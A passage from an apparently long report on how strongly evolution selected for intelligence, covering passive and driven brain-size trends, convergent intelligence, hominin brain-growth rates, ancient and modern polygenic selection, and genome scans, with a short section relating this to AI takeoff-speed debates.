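Suppose a thousand lineages start with the smallest workable brain. At each of 100 steps, every lineage's brain either grows by 10% or shrinks by the same proportion, with equal probability, except that a brain at the minimum can only grow. By the end, the typical brain is about twice the minimum size, the largest is more than 20 times the minimum, and about 80 lineages are back at the minimum. Nothing has favoured large brains, but someone who looked only at the largest brain at each step would see steady growth.

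The palaeobiologist Daniel McShea called this a passive trend, as opposed to a driven trend, in which most lineages tend to move in the same direction. *Approaches to Macroevolution* notes that Gould blamed some apparent trends on a misleading focus on the most extreme members of a group that is becoming more varied. Jerison's data may have this problem. Shultz and Dunbar say that Jerison's analyses show brain sizes becoming more varied over time, which does not by itself show directional selection.

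McShea proposed several ways to tell the two kinds of trend apart. The easiest is to check whether the minimum has risen along with the maximum, as it usually would if most lineages were moving upwards. Among animals as a whole it has not, since sponges still have no neurons and nematodes have a few hundred. Mammals look similar. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, the earliest mammals were probably small-brained, shrew-like creatures, and the Etruscan pygmy shrew still has a brain of under 0.1 g, while the brains of some whales weigh over 9 kg. But a steady minimum is only suggestive, because selection could have pushed many lineages upwards while a few stayed small.

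A better test compares ancestors with their descendants and counts how often the trait rose and how often it fell. In a passive trend, rises and falls are about equally common once a lineage is well above the minimum, while in a driven trend rises are more common. *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* repeats McShea's advice to use only pairs in which both ancestor and descendant are above average, because a lineage near the minimum has little room to fall.

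The figures for primates resemble a result of this test. Brains grew on more than 80% of branches, which is hard to explain as a passive trend. However, Venditti and colleagues inferred ancestral brain sizes from their model, and such inferences are least reliable when there is a trend. The fossil-based study also found its steepest rise in primates, so the primate trend was probably driven. For most other mammal groups, the evidence does not rule out a passive trend.

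McShea's other main test examines how sizes are distributed within a group far from the minimum. If the whole trend is passive, they should be spread about evenly around the group's average, because the minimum is too far away to affect them. If the trend is driven, the group should have a long tail towards large sizes, like the wider distribution. This test needs many species, and Smaers and colleagues had only seven in their great ape group.

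McShea also pointed out that if the primate trend is passive, a species at its upper end is as likely to lose intelligence as to gain it.

### What a driven trend can and can't show

Even a driven trend towards larger brains needn't come from selection for cognition. A trend can arise without any change within species if small-brained species die out more often. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* compared 50 extinct mammals with 291 living ones. The living species had brains 83% larger on average than extinct species of similar body size. The difference fell to 53% after adjusting for differences between orders, and to 14% after fully adjusting for how closely the species were related. Larger brains may have helped species survive, which would be a kind of selection for cognition, but much of the raw difference reflects which branches of the family tree the extinct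 species came from.

Shultz and Dunbar propose that brains grew in some mammal lineages because living in a stable social group means keeping track of allies and rivals. Brains had grown fastest in the lineages where most species today live in such groups, with a correlation of 0.92 across six orders and 0.77 across nine suborders. But six orders is a very small sample, and the researchers used the social lives of modern species to explain changes that began tens of millions of years ago.

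Later evidence on social living is mixed. In *Sociality does not drive the evolution of large brains in eusocial African mole-rats*, solitary species tended to have a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain than social species. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* reaches the conclusion in its title for a group that includes octopuses, which mostly live alone. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* defends the social explanation but limits the link between larger groups and larger brains to monkeys and apes. In other mammals and in birds, brain size differs instead between species that form pair bonds and species that don't.

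Some proposed causes of larger brains have nothing to do with thinking. The neuroscientist Paul Manger has argued that whales evolved large brains to generate heat in cold water. *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition* rejects his account and cites whales' and dolphins' complex behaviour, learning and culture. These are good evidence that whales use their brains for cognition now, but less direct evidence about why the brains first grew.

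### Intelligence that evolved more than once

The best case for widespread selection for cognition is that distantly related animals evolved similar abilities. Crows and octopuses can use tools, and elephants, whales and some birds share many abilities with apes. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor for the evolution of higher forms of intelligence* lists play, altruism, grief and a grasp of abstract numbers among them. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argued in *Life's Solution* (2003) that evolution repeatedly produces the same solutions to common problems, and that intelligence is one of them. On his view, intelligence is useful in so many ways of life that something like human intelligence was likely to evolve eventually.

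A purely passive trend could produce large brains in scattered lineages, but it would not explain why those brains support such similar abilities. Brains also use a lot of energy, so a lineage would be unlikely to keep a very large one for millions of years unless its benefits outweighed the energy it used.

But Conway Morris's argument relies on lineages that evolved intelligence, and estimating how common selection for cognition was also requires counting those that didn't. Cats, baleen whales and mussels had as long to evolve intelligence as dogs, dolphins and octopuses did. The intelligent lineages make up a small share of species and a much smaller share of individuals. The repeated evolution of intelligence shows that it can be advantageous in very different kinds of animal, but not that it usually is.

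The number of separate cases also depends on what the animals inherited from their common ancestors. Even neurons may have evolved twice. Some biologists think comb jellies were the first group to split from all other animals. If so, either sponges and placozoans lost their neurons or comb jellies evolved their own. *The phylogenetic position of ctenophores and the origin(s) of nervous systems* calls it highly improbable that sponges and placozoans both lost their neurons if the common ancestor already had a complex nervous system, and *Alternative neural systems* argues for separate origins.

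The evidence is also mixed on whether brains evolved once or several times. *Cephalopod Brains* says that nervous systems became centralised more than five separate times. *Molecular and morphological analysis of the developing nemertean brain indicates convergent evolution* (Gąsiorowski, Børve and colleagues, 2021) studies ribbon worms, distant relatives of octopuses and segmented worms, and concludes that complex brains evolved more than once within the wider group that includes all three. But *Phylogenetic tracing of midbrain-specific regulatory sequences suggests single origin of eubilaterian brains* argues for one origin, based on DNA that controls genes in the midbrain.

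Hejnol and Lowe (2015), in *Embracing the comparative approach*, point out that the complex gene networks at work in both insect and mouse brains also pattern the bodies of animals with much simpler nervous systems. The shared networks therefore don't prove that the common ancestor of insects and mice had a brain.

Birds and mammals are an easier case, because their common ancestor certainly had a brain, so the question is whether it already had the circuits that make crows and apes intelligent. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues (2025) compared developing chick, gecko and mouse brains and found that the neurons in matching sensory circuits form at different times and in different regions in each animal. They concluded that birds and mammals evolved similar circuits separately. Because these circuits process sensory information, the result supports the separate evolution of circuits that underlie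 intelligence more directly than that of intelligence itself.

Dolphins, elephants and apes are less independent of one another, since all three inherited a neocortex from early mammals. They may also have enlarged the same parts of the brain. *A cerebellar substrate for cognition evolved multiple times independently in mammals* (Smaers, Turner and colleagues, 2018) found that the relative size of the outer cerebellum, which is associated with higher cognition, changed independently in several groups of mammals. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* suggests that there may be only a few ways to wire a nervous system for flexible behaviour. If so, similar brains could result from similar selection pressures and a lack of alternatives.

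Convergence is also evidence about whether Earth was extraordinarily lucky, because humans could have existed without clever crows or octopuses. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman argues from such animals that evolving octopus-level intelligence from a simple worm was probably not very hard. That leaves him with three possibilities: human-level intelligence may also be fairly easy to evolve, there may be a very unlikely step between the intelligence of a chimpanzee or crow and that of a human, or the unlikely event may have come earlier, if the common ancestor happened to have a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. The intelligence of octopuses and crows doesn't rule out the last possibility, because they inherited their nervous systems from the same ancestor as humans.

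## How strongly selection favoured larger brains in human ancestors

Among primates, relative brain size changed fastest on the branch leading to humans, so if selection for cognition was ever strong, it should have been strong there. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives a skull capacity of about 450 cubic centimetres for *Australopithecus*, an African genus of upright apes that lived around 3 million years ago, and 1,350 to 1,500 for modern humans and Neanderthals. A tripling in 3 million years is fast for the fossil record, but the change per generation is so small that very weak selection would be enough to produce it.

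### Two periods of growth

Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, merged 14 earlier studies into one series of 233 fossils from the past 3.2 million years. A straight line through the series, on a logarithmic scale, shows brain size rising from about 375 to about 1,410 cubic centimetres, but the growth was not steady. When Gingerich grouped the fossils into steps of 100,000 years, he found little net change between 3.2 and 2.0 million years ago, growth until 1.5 million years ago, little change until 0.7 million years ago, and growth until about 10,000 years ago. Brains have shrunk slightly since.

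He chose steps of 100,000 years because the fossil dates are uncertain by about that much. The two periods of growth look like random wandering with steps of 50,000 years, and the two quiet periods look like random wandering with steps of 200,000 years. He found no simple match between the turning points and known changes in climate, other animals or human behaviour.

The series follows only the lineage that ended in large brains. Gingerich left out the heavy-jawed relatives of *Australopithecus*, which formed a separate branch, and two small-brained species, *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis*. *H. naledi* lived in southern Africa at the same time as Neanderthals and had a brain of 465 to 610 cubic centimetres. *H. floresiensis* lived on the island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago and made sophisticated tools with a brain of about 430 cubic centimetres, no bigger than an australopith's.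 So the series can show how fast brains grew in one lineage, but not how often selection favoured larger brains among human relatives in general.

### Growth within species

Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, tested whether brains grew within each species over time or mainly when a new species split off. They collected 285 skull capacities and 431 body masses from hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees). Because many of these fossils have an uncertain date, species or body mass, the researchers built 1,000 versions of the data with different plausible values and analysed them with 1,000 plausible family trees.

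Relative brain size rose over time within species. After accounting for body mass and how closely the species were related, the researchers found no additional trend from earlier species to later ones, and the number of splits in a species' ancestry did not predict its brain size. They conclude that the whole expansion came from gains within species, which each species passed on to its successors.

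Brain size also rose faster within later species. The rise was slow in *Australopithecus africanus*, faster in *Homo heidelbergensis* and *Homo sapiens*, and fastest in Neanderthals. Püschel and colleagues take this as evidence against a single weak, constant selection pressure, and say it fits a feedback between brain size and culture, technology, language or social life. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also found that relative brain size grew faster over time in hominins. Its best model combined acceleration with a steady push towards larger brains, but a model with acceleration alone fitted almost as well, so its evidence is stronger for the acceleration than for the steady push.

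Püschel and colleagues found no link between brain and body size within species, but this result depends partly on how they filled gaps in their data. Body mass was missing for 184 of the 285 skulls, so they gave each of these a random value from the range known for its species, which would weaken any link. The result probably holds anyway, because another way of filling the gaps gave the same answer and the link is also weak within living primate species, including humans.

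*Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, a 2023 review, argues by contrast that the record contains long stretches without growth, both in single regions and across the Old World. These do not fit the smooth increase expected if social or other processes within species had driven the trend. Püschel and colleagues' analysis is the better evidence on whether brains grew within species, because it separates that growth from differences between species. It also does not require smooth growth, since species whose brains grew at different rates could produce a record with long pauses. On either account, the strength of selection varied a great deal.

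### How slow the growth was

Human ancestors' brains grew from 450 to 1,350 cubic centimetres over three million years, or 120,000 generations of 25 years each. That is an average of about 0.001% per generation. In the breeding experiment with guppies, brains grew by about 2% per generation at first, roughly 2,000 times faster. At that initial pace, human ancestors would have tripled their brain size in 55 generations, or about 1,400 years.

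The breeder's equation gives the strength of selection needed to produce this growth. The standard deviation of brain volume among living people is about 10% of the average, so Gingerich's long-run trend is 0.0001 standard deviations per generation. If half of the variation in brain size was heritable, a selection gradient of 0.0002 would be enough to produce that trend. A person with a brain 10% larger than average would then have had two more children for every 10,000 that an average person had. The median gradient that Kingsolver and colleagues found for traits in living populations is 800 times larger.

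Even selection this weak changed brain size more than drift could have. Over t generations, drift moves a trait's average up or down by about √(h² × t / Ne) standard deviations. With a heritability (h²) of 0.5, an effective population size (Ne) of 10,000 and the 127,600 generations in Gingerich's series, that is about 2.5 standard deviations, whereas the actual change was about 13. Selection must therefore have favoured larger brains, or a trait that shares genes with brain size, over the period as a whole.

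If selection had been constant at 0.0002, and relative fitness had a variance of 1, as assumed in the chickadee calculation, brain size would have explained only 0.0002² of the variation in fitness, or one part in 25 million. But 0.0002 is an average, and selection in any one generation was probably much stronger.

### Why short-run rates exceed long-run ones

An evolutionary rate is a net change divided by the time it took, so reversals cancel out. If brains grow by 1% in one generation and shrink by 1% in the next, the rate is 1% per generation over the first generation and practically zero over the two together. When steps go up or down at random, the net change grows only with the square root of time, so a rate measured over 100 generations is about a tenth of the rate measured over one.

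Gingerich compared every pair of dates in his series, which gave 4,747 rates over intervals from 20 to about 128,000 generations. Rates were higher over shorter intervals. He extrapolated this relationship to a single generation and inferred a change of 0.15 standard deviations, about 1.5% of brain volume. This is almost exactly the median of 814 rates measured in modern populations, and not far below the guppies' 2%.

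If every step had been that size and in the same direction, brains would have grown by 19,000 standard deviations. If the steps had gone up or down at random, the typical net change would have been about 54. The actual change of 13 is well below both, which suggests that selection kept brain size stable much of the time.

However, some of the change between neighbouring dates is probably noise. The series averages fewer than three skulls per date. Two skulls from the same population differ by about 1.1 standard deviations on average, which looks like rapid evolution if their dates are 20 generations apart. Averaging the skulls within each 100,000-year step removes much of this noise, along with any real short-lived change, and the inferred rate falls steeply.

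| Measurement | Change in brain size per generation |
|---|---|
| Guppy lines, first two generations | about 2% |
| Human ancestors, one-generation step inferred from single dates | 1.5% |
| The same, after averaging within 100,000-year steps | 0.09% |
| The same, after also smoothing across neighbouring steps | 0.03% |
| Human ancestors, long-run trend | 0.001% |

So the factor of 2,000 does not mean that breeders select 2,000 times more strongly on brains than nature did, or that a breeder could have produced human brains in a two-thousandth of the time. The guppies drew on variation that their ancestors already had. But over 120,000 generations, mutation has to supply most of the variation, and a larger brain also needs a body and a way of life that can feed it.

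Allowing for the pauses in brain growth makes less difference. If all the growth happened in Gingerich's two active periods, which together cover about 1.2 million years, brains grew by about 0.003% per generation during them, still about 700 times slower than in the guppies.

### Food, rivals and partners

*Sizing up human brain evolution* (McElreath, 2018) points out that human children put brain growth ahead of body growth more than other apes do, which leaves them smaller, more vulnerable and less productive for longer. Larger brains must have had benefits that made up for this delay. The proposed benefits are ecological (finding and processing food), social (competing and cooperating) and cultural (learning from one another).

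In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, González-Forero and Gardner (2018) used a mathematical model to compare these explanations. The model describes how a female divides her energy over her life between growing brain tissue, reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain lets her learn and remember skills, which bring in more energy when she uses them on four kinds of problem: getting food alone, getting food with a partner, competing against another individual, and competing with a partner against another pair. The model includes measurements of the energy that brain and body tissue use, so it predicts brain size in kilograms.

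The mix of challenges that came closest to producing human adults was 60% problems faced alone, 30% cooperation and 10% competition between groups. Cooperation made brains smaller, because an individual could rely on a partner's skills instead of growing a larger brain. Competition could start an arms race in brain size, but the resulting brains used too much energy to last. Brains of human size also evolved only if learning continued to pay off in people who were already skilled. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could have had this effect, since a skilled person can go on learning from what others know, but they did not model culture.

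The modellers got these percentages by searching for the values that brought adult brain and body size closest to the real ones, not by measuring how human ancestors lived. In *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) say they know of no data to check the percentages against. The model is also a weak test of the social explanation. Cooperation in the model means solving a food problem with someone of the same age, and does not include keeping track of allies and rivals in a stable group, which Shultz and Dunbar thought important.

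### Brain growth as a by-product

González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, used the same model to follow evolution step by step from an ancestor with the brain and body of an australopith. He concluded that direct selection on brain size did not cause the expansion in the model. Every female has the same chance of surviving from one age to the next, and her fertility depends only on her ripe ovarian follicles, the ones that are nearly ready to release an egg. In the two-trait equation from the theory section, with follicles in place of body size, the gradient on brain size is zero, which leaves

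change in brain size = C × β_follicles

C is the genetic covariance between brain size and the number of ripe follicles. The full version sums this covariance over all ages. Brains evolve to be larger because the mutations that enlarge them also tend to give females more ripe follicles later in life.

Brain size and follicle count covary in the model because a larger brain holds more skill, skill brings in more energy, and that energy supports a larger body and more follicles. With more cooperation, and with the benefits of learning running out sooner, the same model produces an australopith-sized brain. González-Forero separates direct selection from total selection, which also includes a trait's indirect effects on fitness. Total selection on skill stayed positive throughout the simulated brain expansion. Selection for cognition includes such indirect effects, so human intelligence is not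 an accident of fertility in this model, which contains plenty of selection for cognition.

Brains in González-Forero's model grow because they are useful, whereas the brains of Atchley's rats grew along with their bodies whether or not the extra tissue helped them. Both are correlated responses in the technical sense, but only the rats' extra brain tissue counts against the idea that cognition was the cause of brain growth.

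González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge that the lack of direct selection follows from how the model defines fitness. If skilled females also survived better, for example by escaping predators, there would be direct selection on skill. They cite studies that found overlap between genes active in the brain and genes active in the testis, and between genes for skull shape and genes active in the female reproductive system. This overlap is consistent with a genetic link between brains and fertility, but it does not show that the link caused larger brains to evolve.

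The model has other limits. It contains only females, who reproduce by cloning. Five of its 26 parameters are set by hand so that growth from birth to adulthood looks human, and three more are fitted to adult brain and body size, so matching the sizes of adult humans is weak evidence that the model is right. Matching the path by which brains evolved would be better evidence, but those results are mixed. The simulated path to *Homo sapiens* agrees fairly well with the fossils. On the path to *Homo heidelbergensis*, brains reach full size about 1.1 million years after the start, which is much too soon. On the path to *Homo habilis*, an early member of our genus, brain size fluctuates between 400 grams and almost a kilogram. The results also depend on starting conditions, and simulated ancestors with small bodies can evolve to have no brain.

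### Did brains pull bodies along?

Human ancestors also evolved bigger bodies, and Grabowski argues that selection on brain size alone could have produced both changes. The American Museum of Natural History's *Bigger brains drove evolution to bigger human bodies* says that body size "just gets pulled along". If so, there is no need to explain separately why bigger bodies were useful.

Lande's genetic correlation of 0.2 between brain and body size gives a rough estimate of how much selection for larger brains would also enlarge bodies. If the two traits are equally heritable, selection that enlarges brains by 13 standard deviations would enlarge bodies by 0.2 × 13, or about 2.6 standard deviations. If body mass has a standard deviation of about 15%, bodies would become almost 50% heavier. In González-Forero's simulations, female body mass increases from about 30 kg to about 50 kg, so selection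 on brains could explain most of an increase that large.

Selection on body mass affects brain size much less than the reverse. Growth in body mass from 30 kg to 50 kg is about 3.4 standard deviations. If selection had acted only on body mass, brains would have grown by about 0.7 standard deviations, or 7%. They actually grew by about 200%. Selection on body mass can therefore explain only a small part of human brain growth, unless the genetic correlation was much higher in early hominins than Lande thought it was in primates.

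That exception matters because this kind of calculation assumes that the genetic correlation stayed constant for millions of years and that selection on other traits, such as fertility, made no difference. González-Forero's model drops both assumptions, so it can reach a different conclusion about the target of selection. Fossils cannot settle the matter, because they preserve neither genetic correlations nor fertility. But under both approaches, larger brains must have been useful in some way, because they used too much energy to evolve otherwise.

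### Selection in the past 14,000 years

Ancient DNA lets geneticists track gene variants through time instead of inferring selection from skull shape. Akbari, Barton and colleagues (*Pervasive findings of directional selection*, 2024 preprint) studied more than 8,000 people who lived in western Eurasia during the past 14,000 years, along with several thousand living people. They looked for variants whose frequency had changed more consistently than migration and mixing between groups could explain, and found several hundred places in the genome where selection had probably acted.

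They also studied polygenic scores, which add up a person's variants across the genome, weighting each by how strongly it is associated with a trait in a large survey of living people. Combinations of variants that today are associated with higher intelligence-test scores, more schooling and higher household income became more common over the period. Akbari and colleagues caution that these traits were measured in modern industrial societies, so it is unclear what selection favoured in early farmers. The same variants might have affected health, patience or the age at which people had children.

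In living populations, selection on such variants seems to run the other way. *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong, Frigge and colleagues, 2017) used data from about 130,000 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. People with higher genetic scores for schooling had fewer children and had them later. The average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. The link with fertility was stronger in women, and it remained after accounting for how much schooling people had received.

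*Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, 2022) tested 33 polygenic scores in about 400,000 British people. Scores that predict more education and higher earnings also predicted fewer children. The effect was concentrated among poorer people, younger parents and people who did not live with a partner, and it reversed among people who had become parents late. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui's explanation is that people who can earn more give up more income when they take time off to raise children, although they can also afford more children.

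A decline of 0.01 standard deviations per decade is about 0.025 per generation, some 240 times faster than the long-run growth of brains. This short-run rate cannot last, since over 1,000 generations it would move the average by 25 standard deviations. The decline also shows how much the direction of selection can depend on circumstances, in this case contraception, careers and the age at which people start families.

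Polygenic scores have known biases. People who share ancestry also tend to share a region, a class and a way of life, so a variant can be associated with schooling without affecting the brain. Parents shape their children's environment as well as passing on genes, and the estimated effects on schooling are considerably smaller when siblings are compared. People also tend to marry others with a similar education, which makes unrelated variants occur together. A score based on one population predicts poorly in others, so differences in average score between populations are not reliable evidence of differences in ability. The same problem applies to comparisons with people who lived thousands of years ago.

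The decline in Iceland and Britain therefore deserves more weight than the ancient increase. The decline is a measured relationship between scores and numbers of children, although the scores measure cognition badly. The ancient increase relies on the same scores and also assumes that variants had similar effects in very different societies. It is a reason to think that selection on traits related to cognition continued after brains stopped growing, but a poor basis for estimating how strong that selection was.

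### Steady selection or a late change

AI forecasters have argued about human evolution because they hope to learn from it how quickly machine intelligence might improve. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, a short time in the history of nervous systems, yet humans now have far more power over their surroundings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, emphasised this contrast in *Surprised by Brains* and later in *Intelligence Explosion Economics*. He argued that evolution had long favoured intelligence as a means to reproduction, and that a fairly small further improvement then gave humans a very large advantage. If AI research works in a similar way, steady progress could lead to a sudden jump in abilities.

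Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Arguments about Fast Takeoff* that until very recently evolution was not selecting for the abilities that make humans so successful. A chimpanzee that could design better technology would not necessarily leave more offspring, so evolution had not made even simple improvements to that ability. Once selection began to favour them, progress looked sudden only because it had barely started before. Christiano also doubts that individual intelligence explains all of human success. He expects AI progress to be smoother because developers will be optimising for useful abilities the whole time.

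The discount for the evolution anchor would be smaller if selection for intelligence was steady than if it was weak until recently.

Brain size is an awkward way to test Christiano's claim against Yudkowsky's, because Christiano's is about what selection favoured and Yudkowsky's is largely about how much additional intelligence was worth. Püschel and colleagues found that brain size grew faster in later species. This fits a change in selection, but it also fits an opportunity that was always there but brought greater benefits as brains improved. The 800,000 years of little change between Gingerich's two periods of growth are harder to reconcile with constant selection for larger brains, though the benefits of more brain tissue may have been balanced by the energy it used.

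Other evidence supports Christiano's view that selection for intelligence was not widespread. Most groups of mammals show no clear trend towards larger relative brains, and nematodes still have a few hundred neurons. But the extreme version of his view, in which nothing selected for better brains before the last few million years, conflicts with the primate record. Brains had been growing on most branches of the primate tree for more than 55 million years before humans appeared. Some of that growth served vision and other specialised abilities, which may have given later selection something to build on.

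Culture complicates both positions. Skull capacity has fallen over the past 10,000 years, the period in which people invented farming, writing and science, so larger brains cannot have caused that part of human success. One reply to Christiano is that human ancestors may have first built up a large capacity for individual learning, and that progress became very fast once they could also accumulate knowledge from one another. The late jump would then have come from a new way of using brains that selection had already enlarged. Similarly, human-sized brains evolve in González-Forero's model only when learning keeps bringing benefits, and he thinks culture could explain why it does.

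Selection on the human line most plausibly favoured larger brains for a long time, weakly on average and with long pauses, and became stronger in the last two million years. This is closer to Christiano's account than to Yudkowsky's, but it still includes a good deal of earlier selection for cognition. Even if all of that selection was strong, it acted on small populations, whose brains performed only a tiny part of the computation in the 10^41 FLOP estimate.

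## What genomes show about the targets of selection

Skulls show how large brains were, but not what else selection was changing in the same animals. DNA keeps traces of selection on every organ, so geneticists can compare the brain with the rest of the body. Most scans of protein-coding genes have found the most adaptation in proteins for immunity, sperm production and smell, while brain proteins are among the slowest to change. If selection in human ancestors had worked mainly on the brain, one might instead expect brain genes to stand out for rapid change.

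### Protein-changing and silent mutations

Cells read a gene three DNA letters at a time, and each triplet stands for one amino acid in a protein. Several triplets can stand for the same amino acid, so some mutations are silent, meaning they leave the protein unchanged. Silent mutations have little effect on fitness and build up at a fairly steady rate, so geneticists use them as a baseline. They divide the rate of protein-changing substitutions by the rate of silent ones, counting each per site where such a change is possible, to get a ratio called dN/dS. A ratio of 1 means that the protein changed without selection. A ratio below 1 means that selection removed harmful changes (constraint), and a ratio above 1 means that it favoured at least some changes (positive selection).

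This test misses most positive selection. Vallender and Lahn (2010), in *Study of Human Brain Evolution at the Genetic Level*, put the ratio for nearly all genes at around 0.2, because most positions in a protein tolerate little change. A gene of 1,200 letters has about 300 silent sites and 900 protein-changing ones. Humans and chimpanzees differ at about 1.6% of silent sites, so the gene would have about five silent differences, and about 14 protein-changing ones if the protein had drifted freely. At a ratio of 0.2, it has only about three protein-changing differences. Even if selection added ten beneficial changes, which is a lot for one protein, the ratio would still be below 1. The ratio also varies a lot by chance, because there are so few silent differences to divide by.

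### Immunity, sperm and smell

*A Scan for Positively Selected Genes* (Nielsen, Bustamante and colleagues, 2005) compared 13,731 human genes with their chimpanzee counterparts and tested the 8,079 that had enough data. Protein-changing substitutions had accumulated at a higher rate than silent ones in 733 genes, but the difference was statistically significant in only 35. If no gene had been under selection, chance alone would have produced about 400 significant results. There were far fewer because selection had limited changes to most proteins.

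Genes involved in immunity and defence had the most evidence of positive selection, and genes for smell and sperm production were also prominent. When the researchers sorted genes by the tissue where each is most active, only the testis group had a clear excess of positive selection. The 83 genes most active in the brain had significantly less evidence of it than the rest.

The immune result is easy to explain, because viruses and bacteria evolve quickly and their hosts have to keep adapting to them. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that cell death could explain the result for sperm genes. Up to 75% of developing sperm cells self-destruct, and a mutation that helps a cell survive will spread even if it doesn't benefit the animal that carries it. Selection may later favour other mutations that undo any harm it causes. Competition between the sperm of different males could also explain the pattern,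 and neither process would make an animal more intelligent.

Later scans used more species and different methods. *Patterns of Positive Selection in Six Mammalian Genomes* (Kosiol, Vinař and colleagues, 2008) found significant evidence of positive selection in 400 of about 16,500 genes. Other researchers look for selective sweeps, in which a beneficial variant spreads quickly and carries the surrounding DNA with it, leaving a stretch of chromosome with unusually little variation. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (2025) found 143 candidate regions for full sweeps and 86 for partial ones among the great apes, and most of the partial ones had not been reported before. Signs of selection in a cluster of immune genes called the MHC were among the strongest 0.1% in the genome.

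Many of these signals have little to do with what makes humans unusual. Enard, Depaulis and Roest Crollius (2010), in *Human and Non-Human Primate Genomes Share Hotspots of Positive Selection*, found an unexpectedly large number of genes with signs of a sweep in several primate species at once. They argue that such genes are less likely to explain human cognition. Scans also don't show many more selected genes on the human line than on the chimpanzee line, even though human brains tripled in size. Arbiza, Dopazo and Dopazo (2006), in *Positive Selection, Relaxation, and Acceleration*, found 108 positively selected genes in humans and 577 in chimpanzees, though errors in early chimpanzee sequences may have inflated the chimpanzee count. *CEGA*, a newer method that also uses variation within each species, found 1,145 in humans and 1,081 in chimpanzees.

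### The share driven by viruses

The McDonald–Kreitman test estimates how much adaptation occurred by comparing the differences between species with the variation within one. Suppose that in a set of genes, people vary at 100 silent sites and 60 protein-changing ones. If no protein change had ever been beneficial, humans and chimpanzees should also have 60 protein-changing differences for every 100 silent ones. If there are 80, the surplus is 20 out of 80, or 25%. Beneficial mutations can explain the surplus, because they spread so fast that geneticists rarely see them as variation within a species, but the differences they leave between species are permanent. The test can detect adaptation even in genes where selection removes most changes to the protein.

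In *Viruses are a dominant driver of protein adaptation in mammals*, Enard, Cai and colleagues (2016) applied the test to 9,861 proteins shared by 24 mammals. They used published laboratory work to identify 1,256 proteins that physically interact with viruses. For the proteins that don't, the simple test gave an adaptive share of −2%, which is impossible. Slightly harmful variants can hide adaptation, because they add to the variation within a species but seldom spread to the whole species. They therefore estimated the adaptive share separately for variants of different frequencies, then extrapolated to variants carried by the whole species.

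| | Proteins that interact with viruses | Other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Number of proteins | 1,256 | 8,605 |
| Amino-acid changes on the human line | 1,897 | 14,370 |
| Of these, adaptive | 512 (27%) | 1,293 (9%) |

Virus-interacting proteins make up 13% of the set but account for 28% of its adaptive changes. Four-fifths of these proteins have no known role in immunity. One is aminopeptidase N, an enzyme on the cell surface that some coronaviruses use to enter cells. The ancestor of mammals had a site on this enzyme where a sugar attaches, and several coronaviruses need that sugar to bind to the enzyme. Across 84 mammal species, the site disappeared independently 11 times and returned only twice, probably because ancient coronaviruses killed or weakened animals that had it.

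Viruses probably did not drive all 512 adaptive changes, because these proteins would probably have adapted somewhat anyway. At the 9% rate found in other proteins, about 170 of their changes would have been adaptive without viruses. That leaves about 340, or 19% of all the adaptive changes. Enard and colleagues think their estimate is too low, because biologists keep discovering proteins that viruses use, and viruses can also drive changes in proteins they never touch. Bacteria and other parasites would raise the share further, so a fifth is a cautious estimate of how much protein adaptation pathogens drove. Shulman and Bostrom gave this kind of evolutionary race as an example of selection unrelated to thinking.

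*An efficient and robust ABC approach* (2024) reports that later analyses have repeatedly found frequent and strong adaptation in virus-interacting proteins. In the past 50,000 years, RNA viruses, which include influenza viruses and coronaviruses, drove more of this adaptation than DNA viruses did.

The total amount of adaptation is much less certain than the ranking of functions. Enard and colleagues' figures imply that 11% of the amino-acid changes were adaptive. *Uncovering adaptive evolution in the human lineage* (Gayà-Vidal and Albà, 2014) used a different cut-off for which variants to count and got 0.2% across all human genes, but 40% in a subset that had changed unusually fast.

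### Whether brain genes sped up

Geneticists have disagreed about whether brain genes evolved faster in the lineage leading to humans. Dorus, Vallender and colleagues (2004), in *Accelerated evolution of nervous system genes in the origin of Homo sapiens*, found that nervous system genes changed faster in primates than in rodents, especially genes involved in the system's development. Within primates, the acceleration was greatest in the human lineage. According to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which employed the senior author, Bruce Lahn, the team compared 214 genes from humans, macaques, rats and mice. About 17 of the roughly two dozen genes that had sped up most in humans help to control brain size or behaviour. Lahn concluded that selection for intelligence was far more intense in human evolution than in that of other mammals.

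Faster genetic change does not necessarily mean stronger selection. Drift overwhelms weak selection in small populations, and primates probably have smaller effective populations than rodents. Slightly harmful mutations that selection would remove in mice can therefore spread in apes across the genome, including in brain genes. Distinguishing drift from stronger selection requires comparing brain genes with the rest of the genome in each lineage.

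Wang, Chien and colleagues (2006), in *Rate of Evolution in Brain-Expressed Genes in Humans and Other Primates*, compared some 1,700 genes from macaque brains with their human and chimpanzee counterparts. The dN/dS ratio of brain genes was higher on the human and chimpanzee lines (about 0.16) than on the macaque line (0.13), but so was the average over all genes (0.22 for humans, 0.21 for chimpanzees and 0.17 for macaques). Brain genes changed at roughly three-quarters of the average rate in all three, so the faster rate in apes was not specific to them. In a larger combined set that left out the slowest genes, the proportion was 63% for humans, 70% for chimpanzees and 72% for macaques, so human brain genes may even have slowed down relative to the average. Wang and colleagues point out that Dorus and colleagues had compared brain genes with only 99 others, which happened to evolve slowly.

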